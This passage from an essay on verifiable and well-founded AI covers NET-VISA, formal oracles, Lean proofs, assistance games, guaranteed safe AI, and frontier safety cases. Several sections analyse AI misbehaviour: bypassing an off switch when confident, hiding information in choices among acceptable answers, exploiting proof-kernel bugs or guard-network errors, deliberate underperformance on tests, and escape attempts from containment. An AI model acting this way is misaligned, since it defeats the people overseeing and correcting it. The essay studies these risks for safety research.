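When the alarm sounds, the probability that the tank is hot is

$$P(\text{Hot} \mid \text{Alarm}) = \frac{980 + 5}{6{,}969} \approx 14\%.$$

An operator who finds this surprisingly low can see why in the table, which shows that 72 per cent of alarms come from faulty sensors. If maintenance records show that sensors are faulty 5 per cent of the time, the operator changes one number and the answer drops to 3.6 per cent. A network trained on old alarms might also arrive at 14 per cent, but nobody could identify the parameter that stands for faulty sensors.

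With a second sensor of the same kind, if both alarms sound and the sensors fail independently, the probability that the tank is hot is 96 per cent. If the sensors share a power supply, and a fault in it makes both alarms sound together half the time, the probability is only 16 per cent. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but nothing in the first program would alert anyone to the shared power supply. An engineer has to think of it, as with any common-cause failure. The program also doesn't include the possibility of a welder working next to the sensor, so it would attribute the resulting alarm to heat or a fault.

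Russell's slides include a program of a few lines that looks for fake accounts on a website. It assumes that honest people have one login each, that dishonest people typically have about a hundred, and that logins with the same owner nearly always recommend each other after a transaction. A computer can then use the recommendations to estimate which logins belong to the same person, without being told how many people there are.

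### Listening for nuclear tests

Seismologists have a similar problem when they monitor compliance with the treaty that bans nuclear tests. About 120 seismic stations around the world send recordings of vibrations to a data centre in Vienna, where software flags sudden increases as "arrivals". As many as 90 per cent of these are noise. Another program has to work out which of the rest came from the same earthquake or explosion, without knowing how many events there were. According to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), the older program for this task missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it reported were spurious.

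Their replacement, NET-VISA, uses a probabilistic model with separate parts for how often events happen, where they happen, how waves travel through the Earth, and how likely each station is to detect them. If $x$ is a possible set of events and $y$ is the arrivals, the program looks for the set that maximises

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

The first factor is how plausible the events are in themselves, and the second is how well they explain the arrivals. If a nearby station recorded nothing, that counts as evidence against an event. Older methods typically ignored this evidence. On seven days of data that Arora and colleagues had kept out of training, NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the older program and reported no more false ones.

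The gain held up in operation. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list included 86 per cent of the events that human analysts finally accepted, while the older program's list included 70 per cent. NET-VISA therefore missed 55 per cent fewer events. The comparison isn't fully independent, because the analysts had used both lists. According to *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, NET-VISA is generally better but misses some events that the older program finds.

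However, about 53 per cent of the events on NET-VISA's list matched none that the analysts accepted, compared with 56 per cent for the older program. Some of the unmatched events were probably real but too small to qualify. Even so, understanding a system's parts makes its errors easier to explain but not rare, so people still need to check most of its output.

Knowing what each part of a model means helps people question its assumptions. NET-VISA's model puts 99.9 per cent of the probability for an event's location near past earthquakes and spreads the other 0.1 per cent evenly over the globe. Evaluators asked whether the program might therefore miss a secret test in a place without earthquakes. They could check this for North Korea's 2013 test, which received a total score of 821.5 after the location term had lowered it by only 12.7. Arora and colleagues also state that the model assumes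 events happen independently, which they know is false because one earthquake often sets off others.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says that the first version of the model took only a few minutes to write. The project began in 2009, but analysts didn't start using NET-VISA's list until 2018, and then only as a supplement. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) were still testing it when they presented *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. In 2025, a working group of the treaty's member states approved it as the new starting point for the analysts' review, according to the treaty organisation (CTBTO, 2026). NET-VISA, Russell's own best example, went through years of testing, although he told safety researchers that a system that is safe by construction needs none. The tests were necessary because no analysis of the model could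 show how closely it matched the Earth.

### An oracle restricted to valid steps

Russell proposes a much stricter design for reasoning, which he calls a formal oracle. It only chooses the next mathematically correct step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. For example, from "every prime above 2 is odd" and "$p$ is a prime above 2", it may conclude that $p$ is odd, but no rule of inference permits it to conclude that $p$ is even.

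A rule of inference is sound if it never leads from true statements to a false one, and a chain of sound steps is sound too. The component that chooses the steps can therefore be a network that nobody understands. If the network chooses badly, the oracle wastes time or finds no proof, but it never proves anything false from true premises. Choosing well is difficult because the number of possible routes grows quickly: with 100 valid steps available at each of 50 stages, there are $10^{100}$.

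Russell said in his 2024 talk that such an oracle can't lie to or manipulate people, and that it would be reasonably easy to prove safe. He presented it as a third option if the world ever has to choose between shutting AI down and letting it cause a catastrophe.

Soundness guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. If an engineer enters the wrong strength for a reactor's steel, the oracle can still give a valid proof that the reactor will hold. A valid proof can also help somebody design a weapon. The claim about manipulation is too strong if the oracle decides which true conclusions people see, because a one-sided selection can mislead them. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposes limiting how much information a question-answering AI can transmit, which soundness does not do. A formal oracle is safest when people choose the question and a yes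 or no is enough.

### Proofs written by machines

Mathematicians now have something close to a formal oracle. A language model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Unlike Russell's oracle, the model can write invalid steps, but the kernel rejects any proof that contains one.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean. Most attempts apparently produced nothing publishable, which wasted computing time but did not affect the proofs that passed.

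OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results had gone out without full verification. A proof checker's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so the withdrawn arguments had presumably not passed such a check in that form.

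Checking a solution can also take less time than finding it. OpenAI reported that its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises people to treat OpenAI's claims about how its model found the results as unverified until others can use the model. He is right, but the correctness of a Lean proof doesn't depend on how it was found. Such proofs are the strongest evidence for Russell's idea that an opaque system can do valuable work while a component that people understand determines which results are accepted.

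The first of two remaining weaknesses is that the model may prove the wrong statement. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without showing that the two are equivalent. People make similar mistakes. In a Lean community (2026) discussion, one participant presented a solution to a problem that a database had labelled as open research. Another pointed out that the formal statement was only a trivial bound mathematicians already knew.

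The other is that the kernel may have a bug. In July 2026, Lean's developers announced a fix for a fault that let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted (Lean, 2026). In standard logic, every statement follows from a falsehood, so someone exploiting the fault could "prove" any theorem. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lean users can also check a proof with several independently written kernels. One of these, nanoda, didn't have this fault but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the first fault, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

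In the two-channel bound, the chance $q$ that the checker is imperfect is small but not zero. Independent checkers give less protection when someone looks for faults in all of them, and a training process could have the same effect. If developers reward a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, they also reward it for finding a bug in the kernel.

### Supplying the objective

Neither a probabilistic program nor a theorem prover has a built-in goal of benefiting anyone. Russell proposes defining the machine's objective through an assistance game. In the simplest version, one person and one machine both try to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows it. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences the person might have, and updates these probabilities as it observes what the person does, asks for and forbids.

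The best-known result concerns the off switch. Suppose the machine is considering an action whose value to the person is an unknown number $U$. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person stop it. If the person stops it exactly when $U$ is negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

The left side is the average value of deferring to the person, so the machine never does better by bypassing the switch. For example, if an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −12, acting at once is worth 1.2 on average and deferring is worth 6.

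The inequality depends on the person making the right decision. If people choose wrongly one time in five, deferring in this example is still worth 3.84. But if the machine also assigns a 95 per cent probability to the action being good, acting at once is worth 8.9 and deferring only 7.48. A machine with enough confidence in an action and a high enough estimate of human error therefore has a reason to bypass the switch. To keep it deferring, developers would have to get both its uncertainty and its model of human error right.

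Russell also reports a proof that a machine that solves the game has, on average, at least zero value to people. The proof depends on assumptions about the machine's starting probabilities. For instance, if the machine gives someone's real preferences a probability of zero, no evidence can correct it. Russell lists many open problems. One is that people act against their own preferences. A chess player may make a losing move, and a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a machine might learn to change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. In his 2024 talk, Russell added that new failures appear when the players can see only part of the situation.

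He also reported that, on a larger task, a system that solves an assistance game can now work out what a player of the video game Minecraft is building and help with it. The theorems, however, describe exact solutions to assistance games. If developers train a network to approximate a solution, they still have to show that the network behaves like the exact one.

### When the parts are learned

The alarm program is easy to understand partly because a heat sensor is a simple device. If engineers replace the sensor with a camera and a network that detects smoke, the line containing "0.99" is as readable as before, but the number now depends on fog, steam, lighting and everything else that can change in an image. The engineers have to state an operating domain for the network and count its failures, as they would for any other network. The surrounding program still lets them add a thermometer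 and calculate how much it helps, provided they know when the thermometer and the network fail together.

Russell accepts using deep learning for perception. In 2022, he predicted that within a decade AI would return to modular systems built on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw images and sound. He gave Waymo as an example. If he describes its design correctly, the best safety record of any AI system partly supports his argument. But that record comes from counting crashes, not from analyzing the properties of the car's components.

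Language is a harder test than vision. Before a well-founded medical assistant could reason about a patient, some component would have to translate a parent's statement, such as "my little one has had two of the pink ones", into a drug, a dose and an age. If that component is a neural network and it gets the age wrong, the advice can be dangerous even if every later step is valid. Formal proofs carry a similar risk, because a valid proof may prove the wrong theorem, but a mathematician can compare the formal statement with the original, while a parent can't be expected to check a logical formula.

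### Readable at any size?

A system also gets harder to understand as it grows. Russell mentions Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that in May 2020 held 500 billion facts about five billion things. Anyone can read each fact, but reading them all at one per second would take nearly 16,000 years. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the database contains 50 million errors. People can trace and correct an error once they notice it, which is an advantage over a network's parameters, but they still need a way to find the errors.

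Russell replies that well-defined representations don't have to be written by hand. He gives science as an example of one that people learned from data. The comparison supports the idea that such knowledge can grow very large, but science took centuries to get this far, with many thousands of people checking small parts of it.

Calculation also limits this approach, because each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of combinations, as with the switches in a network. NET-VISA may create hundreds of thousands of variables while it runs, so it can't examine every combination. It starts from a guess, makes random changes and keeps those that improve the score. When it gets an event wrong, its developers can calculate the score of the correct answer. If that answer scores higher than the one NET-VISA chose, the search failed, and if it scores lower, the model is wrong. Developers of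 a large network have no comparably simple way to tell these two kinds of error apart.

Companies tried building AI from readable knowledge in the 1980s, when they made "expert systems" out of rules dictated by specialists. Russell told the Carnegie Council (2020) that the boom fizzled out because the technology wasn't robust enough for real applications. He also notes that some of those systems handled uncertainty with improvised arithmetic. Such a system might treat two alarms with a shared power supply as independent evidence that the tank was hot. Probabilistic programs avoid this error if someone includes the power supply in the model. Another common explanation for the failure of expert systems is that specialists could never finish writing down the exceptions to their rules. Probabilistic programs help less with this problem. To solve it, they would have to learn their own structure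 from data across a broad range of subjects while keeping their parts intelligible.

The successes of 2025 and 2026 don't settle whether that is possible. Seismologists had a theory of how waves travel before anyone wrote NET-VISA, and mathematicians had precise rules for what counts as a proof, but general conversation has no such theory or rules. According to the Hungarian government's account of one of his lectures, Russell expects progress in most of today's AI to stall and recommends probabilistic programming instead. The most capable general-purpose systems are still large networks. In 2024, Russell said that researchers were not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy a system based on assistance games, and that this was "still some distance away".

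## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Russell has also backed a proposal that leaves the network opaque and checks its actions against a mathematical model of its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls a family of such designs "guaranteed safe AI". Its co-authors include Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro.

Each design has three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs change the world. The safety specification states which changes are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that outsiders can check, showing that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. A world model lets engineers prove things about the consequences of the AI's outputs, whereas verifying the network alone only establishes facts about the outputs themselves. Proponents hope that the world is sometimes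 easier to describe than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than whatever makes a program play chess well.

### A proof about a reservoir

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir, and a town floods if the water rises above 10 metres. In the world model, rain and rivers add between 0 and 20 centimetres an hour, and fully open gates remove 30. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. Engineers let the AI do anything while the level is at or below 9.8 metres. If an hour begins with the water above that, a short conventional program opens the gates fully.

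The proof has two cases and doesn't require forecasting the rain or looking inside the network. If the level is 9.8 metres or lower at the start of an hour, it is at most 10 metres at the end, even with the gates shut. If it starts between 9.8 and 10 metres, it falls by at least 10 centimetres. In both cases the next hour starts at 10 metres or below, so the same argument applies to every later hour.

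Rain can be heavier than any fixed range, so suppose hydrologists calculate that the inflow exceeds 20 centimetres an hour with a probability of at most one in a million a year. Under the model, the chance of a flood is then at most one in a million a year. But the model may be wrong. Debris could jam the gates, or a dam upstream could burst. If $b$ is the bound under the model and $m$ is the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then in the worst case

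$$P(\text{flood}) \le (1-m)\,b + m.$$

With $m$ at 1 per cent, the total is 1.0001 per cent. Halving $m$ would halve the total, but a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it. The true risk may be lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a flood, but we can't tell from the proof how much lower.

Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar calculation in a footnote. If the model has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, the system meets its specification for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000 per hour, this bound falls to 42 per cent after a year. Keeping it at 99 per cent requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 870,000. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by observation alone would take about 300 years of hourly records without a mismatch. Physics can supply some of the missing confidence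 in a model of water in a channel, but much less in a model of people.

### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities | The specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
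| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: people write formal rules for a few limited properties | A complete description of everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A valid bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the search can stop early and engineers still know how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true failure probability, relative to the model.

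The rankings don't measure how feasible each option is, and nobody knows how to write the highest level of specification. A high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 1 world model is a trained black box, so even a flawless proof would be about a simulator that nobody understands.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) starts with computers and proposes using "proof-carrying code", software that can output a proof that it meets a specification. For example, a hospital might require that a scheduling program never send patient records outside its network. The hospital's computer checks the proof and won't run the program if any step is invalid. The hospital only has to trust the checker, just as Lean's users only have to trust its kernel. The checker can be a few hundred lines long.

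Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard for hardware that runs only such code, with specifications that depend on the risk. The hardware would need its own proofs, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware. Some chips could work only in a permitted place or until a certain date. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, and suggest that controlling this hardware could also slow the development of the most advanced AI.

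The global standard is still a proposal, but verified software has worked on a smaller scale. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, gives an example in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. She adds that the effort needed for such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the system.

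### Heeding the most alarming plausible theory

Nobody could write by hand a world model that covers everything a general-purpose AI might do. Bengio's "Scientist AI" would instead learn many theories of the world and assign each a probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a system could veto dangerous actions without knowing which theory is true.

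Suppose the AI at the reservoir proposes keeping the gates shut for a week, and three theories of the local weather fit the records.

| Theory | Probability given the records | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 29% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of a flood is 0.86 per cent, so a guard with a limit of 1 per cent would approve the plan. But if theory C is true, the town has a 50 per cent chance of flooding. Bengio and colleagues would judge the plan by the still-plausible theory that gives the highest chance of a flood.

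They rank the theories by probability and count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Setting $\alpha$ at 5 per cent excludes C and gives an estimated risk of 1 per cent. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 per cent includes C and raises the estimate to 50 per cent.

Let $p^*$ be the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If $\alpha < \delta p^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every proposed action,

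$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{plausible theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory}).$$

This works because the true theory generates the data, so the data rarely lower its probability by much. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta p^*$ is at most $\delta$. As long as its probability stays above that level, the true theory remains on the plausible list, and the most alarming theory on the list is at least as alarming as the true one.

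A simpler version of the bound needs no $\alpha$. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which is C in the table. After enough data, that theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, and it assumes independent observations from an unchanging source. That assumption fails when an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

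Both versions require the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. In the weather example, one of the three theories must be exactly right. With a huge number of candidates, the true one may start with a probability of one in a million. A 99 per cent guarantee then needs an $\alpha$ below one in 100 million. The guard would have to account for very unlikely theories, and one of them would probably predict a disaster from almost any action.

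Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small game with ten actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. Since the theories started out equally probable, a 99 per cent guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about one in 100,000. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guard rejected almost every action. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. With an intermediate $\alpha$, it did about as well as a guard that used the average.

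The game also shows that limiting the risk of each action is not enough. A guard given the true theory still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10 per cent risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, including how to avoid excessive caution and how to turn an ordinary-language ban on "harm" into a condition whose probability can be estimated. They expect to estimate the probabilities with neural networks, because exact calculation would take too long. An agent might then learn to exploit errors in those networks, a weakness the guard would share with chatbot filters.

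### A British programme changes course

The largest practical attempt described here is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's founding director. He planned "gatekeepers" that would check an AI's decisions before they reached a system such as an electricity grid. Successful demonstrations were supposed to persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

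In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He thought commercial models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, leaving room for a safer alternative, but companies made it available.

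Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. She now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs, and cybersecurity is their first application. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026, ARIA invited teams to build verified components and other teams to attack them.

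The pharmaceutical supply chain project that ARIA features on its website is still at a preparatory stage. Its team has interviewed more than 80 specialists, built mathematical models of the processes and chosen promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems.

The programme's goal has also changed. It first aimed to show that a powerful AI could act in the world under a guarantee. Its first priority is now to have AI write proofs about other software, partly to protect that software from attackers who use AI. This work could be very useful without showing that any AI model is safe.

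### Do the proofs reach the world?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers used a verification tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered errors in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

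Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather study the particular threats directly. The reservoir calculation supports him on where the risk lies, since nearly all of it comes from $m$. But the model gives critics specific assumptions to challenge, such as that the gates never jam.

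Dickson also argues that the most serious dangers are too complicated to model. *Provably safe systems* and the 2024 paper both discuss machines that make DNA to order, which someone could use to create a new virus. To predict what an unfamiliar virus would do, he says, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

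Supporters reply that a model can be conservative and the question it answers can be narrow. The reservoir model is correct without being precise, because it gives a range for the rain and the proof covers the whole range. A DNA machine could block anything on a list of known pathogens without simulating a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the 2024 paper also proposes limiting the risk from *any* sequence, and the reply doesn't answer Dickson's objection to that.

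Conservative models can also become useless. One reader asked Ammann how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. Assuming that a person might do anything after reading a message would be safe, but a verifier that used this assumption would have to block every message.

Dickson also objects that nobody can measure the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Ammann answers that exact starting conditions matter only for exact predictions. The reservoir's guard needs only the water level, and an allowance for error in the gauge would cover an imprecise reading. She also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The simulation represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most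 human players. Beating most players is a much lower standard than a guarantee, and she acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches control to a simpler backup when they disagree. If the reservoir rises 25 centimetres in an hour, the model is wrong and the gates should open at once. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. His remark applies to claims of certainty, but when a guarantee depends on a model, monitoring reduces the main risk, that the model is wrong. If it catches nine out of ten model errors in time, it cuts that risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is still a thousand times the bound in the proof.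 It can't help when the same fault disables the backup, as jammed gates would.

Guarantees are also easier to obtain over short periods. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover the situation after the AI's next step or two. The reservoir's 9.8-metre rule works this way. A chatbot has no equivalent backup, because nobody can undo the effect of a message that has persuaded someone to do something dangerous.

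A deceptive AI could also hide information in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 answers would pass the verifier, each choice can carry 10 bits, and 100 choices can carry 1,000 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the accepted answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which carries at most one bit. Many mathematical questions have a single correct answer, but most requests for a program or a plan have more than one.

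### Help from AI, and trust between strangers

Supporters expect AI to make all this work take much less effort. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but not that it would soon help enough with modelling or specification, problems on which he said human experts had already spent millions of hours. The machine-written Lean proofs of 2026 support his prediction about proofs. The supply-chain team's interviews suggest that much of the modelling work still consists of asking people how things are done.

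Dalrymple and colleagues make the more ambitious argument that an AI could seize control only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model accurately. But a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try, even though the AI needs only one to work. An AI could also predict people well using knowledge that no human can read or check.

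Dickson's last objection is about trust between organisations. Even if a proof about a DNA machine is valid, a buyer can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches the one in the proof. The problem is worse for a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. He concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections. Tamper-evident hardware is meant to reduce the problem, and Ammann's 2026 plan lists it among the programme's open challenges.

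### Where a guarantee is plausible

The first column below includes several uses that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The prospects depend mainly on what the world model has to contain.

| Use | What the world model must describe | Prospects for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | Permitted inputs and the powers of an attacker | Good, apart from faults in the hardware |
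| Controlling a reservoir or similar equipment | Well-understood physics and a backup that works | Good within stated limits |
| Driving in a city | The behaviour of other road users | Partial, for example a rule about braking distance |
| Screening DNA orders | A list of known pathogens, or all of human biology | Good for the list, remote for unknown threats |
| Giving medical advice in conversation | The patient's body and what the patient will do with the advice | Remote |

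Dickson himself recommends more verification of the software that runs power plants and water treatment works, so the two sides agree about much of the upper half of the table. They disagree mainly about general-purpose AI, whose world model would have to include the people it talks to. Meeting Russell's limit on extinction this way would require showing that the chance of a dangerous error in that model is below one in 100 million a year.

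## Judging a safety case for a frontier model

A developer that has tested a model, monitored it in use, studied its internals and added safeguards still has to explain why these steps are sufficient. The usual format for this explanation is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The objective sets the standard. In the example, the model must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope defines when the case applies. The example covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, and the case expires once better prompting, better tools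 or further training could have improved the model by more than a stated margin. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts, and the argument explains why that evidence shows that the model meets the objective.

Developers can easily neglect the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. Suppose a model fails all 40 tasks in a hacking test, and its developer concludes that it can't break into a company's network. That follows only if the tasks were no harder than a real break-in and the testers got the model to do its best. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that a published AI safety case template omits such reasoning and links evidence directly to a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

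### From reactors to the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly told companies which design rules to follow, but after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that such rules didn't encourage companies to assess their own systems thoroughly. In 1992, four years after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, Britain introduced regulations requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. Buhl and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

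A reviewer is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the company shows otherwise, but the people writing the safety case may assume it is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork, left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot-air duct.

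Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms a decision already made. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model and announced a release date has an obvious motive to produce such a case.

### A short case for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new coding agent won't break into another organisation's computers and do serious damage. For that to happen, the agent must be capable of it ($C$), attempt it ($A$), and get past the safeguards ($F$), so

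$$P(\text{harm}) = P(C) \times P(A \mid C) \times P(F \mid A, C).$$

The developer can try to show that any of the three factors is small.

Developers use tests of an agent's hacking ability to support the claim that it cannot do the damage. The claim fails if the testers didn't draw out everything the model can do, or if the model deliberately underperformed. It also stops being true as models improve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could make this claim about the strongest models. Tests can also become less informative as models improve. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic now has less confidence in its assessment of whether its models could automate AI research, because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability.

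To support the claim that their safeguards would stop the agent, developers attack those safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of its strongest models try to escape from the systems that contain them. But a safeguard that withstands every attack may still not be running everywhere it is needed. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. More tests of the filters would not have revealed this, because finding it required checking where they were switched on.

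The remaining claim is that the agent would not attempt the damage. The evidence comes from alignment evaluations, monitoring what the model writes and, to a small extent, interpretability. The claim can fail if the model recognises tests or is given a new kind of work. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes letting some staff use a model trained for very long tasks. The staff saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access.

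Suppose the three factors are one in 10, one in 100 and one in 100 over a year. The chance of harm is then one in 100,000. If the next model can certainly do the damage, the chance rises to one in 10,000. A more capable model is probably also better at evading safeguards, and if it gets past them one time in ten, the chance rises to one in 1,000. Losing the inability claim therefore raises the risk by more than a factor of ten, because the same growth in ability weakens the other evidence.

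### What Anthropic means by "low"

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first, and was done as a practice run.

| Assessment | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| Pilot report on models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
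| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026, mainly on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then deals separately with known misalignment and misalignment it might have missed. It considers it "very unlikely" that the models have unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Alone, each reason supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

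Several moderate reasons to think a model is safe can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and a check passes every aligned model but also one misaligned model in five. Passing the check lowers the chance to 2.2 per cent, and passing a second, independent check lowers it to 0.4 per cent. If both checks miss the same models, the second adds nothing. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could cause both checks to miss the same models.

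A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, rewrites Anthropic's argument as a sum of products. For each type of misalignment, it multiplies three factors, which are roughly the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do and the chance that safeguards fail. For misalignment already observed, the post lists these as "high", "low" and "low". For the unknown, pervasive type, it lists the chance that the problem exists as "very low" and the chance that safeguards fail as "somewhat low", but leaves the harm blank.

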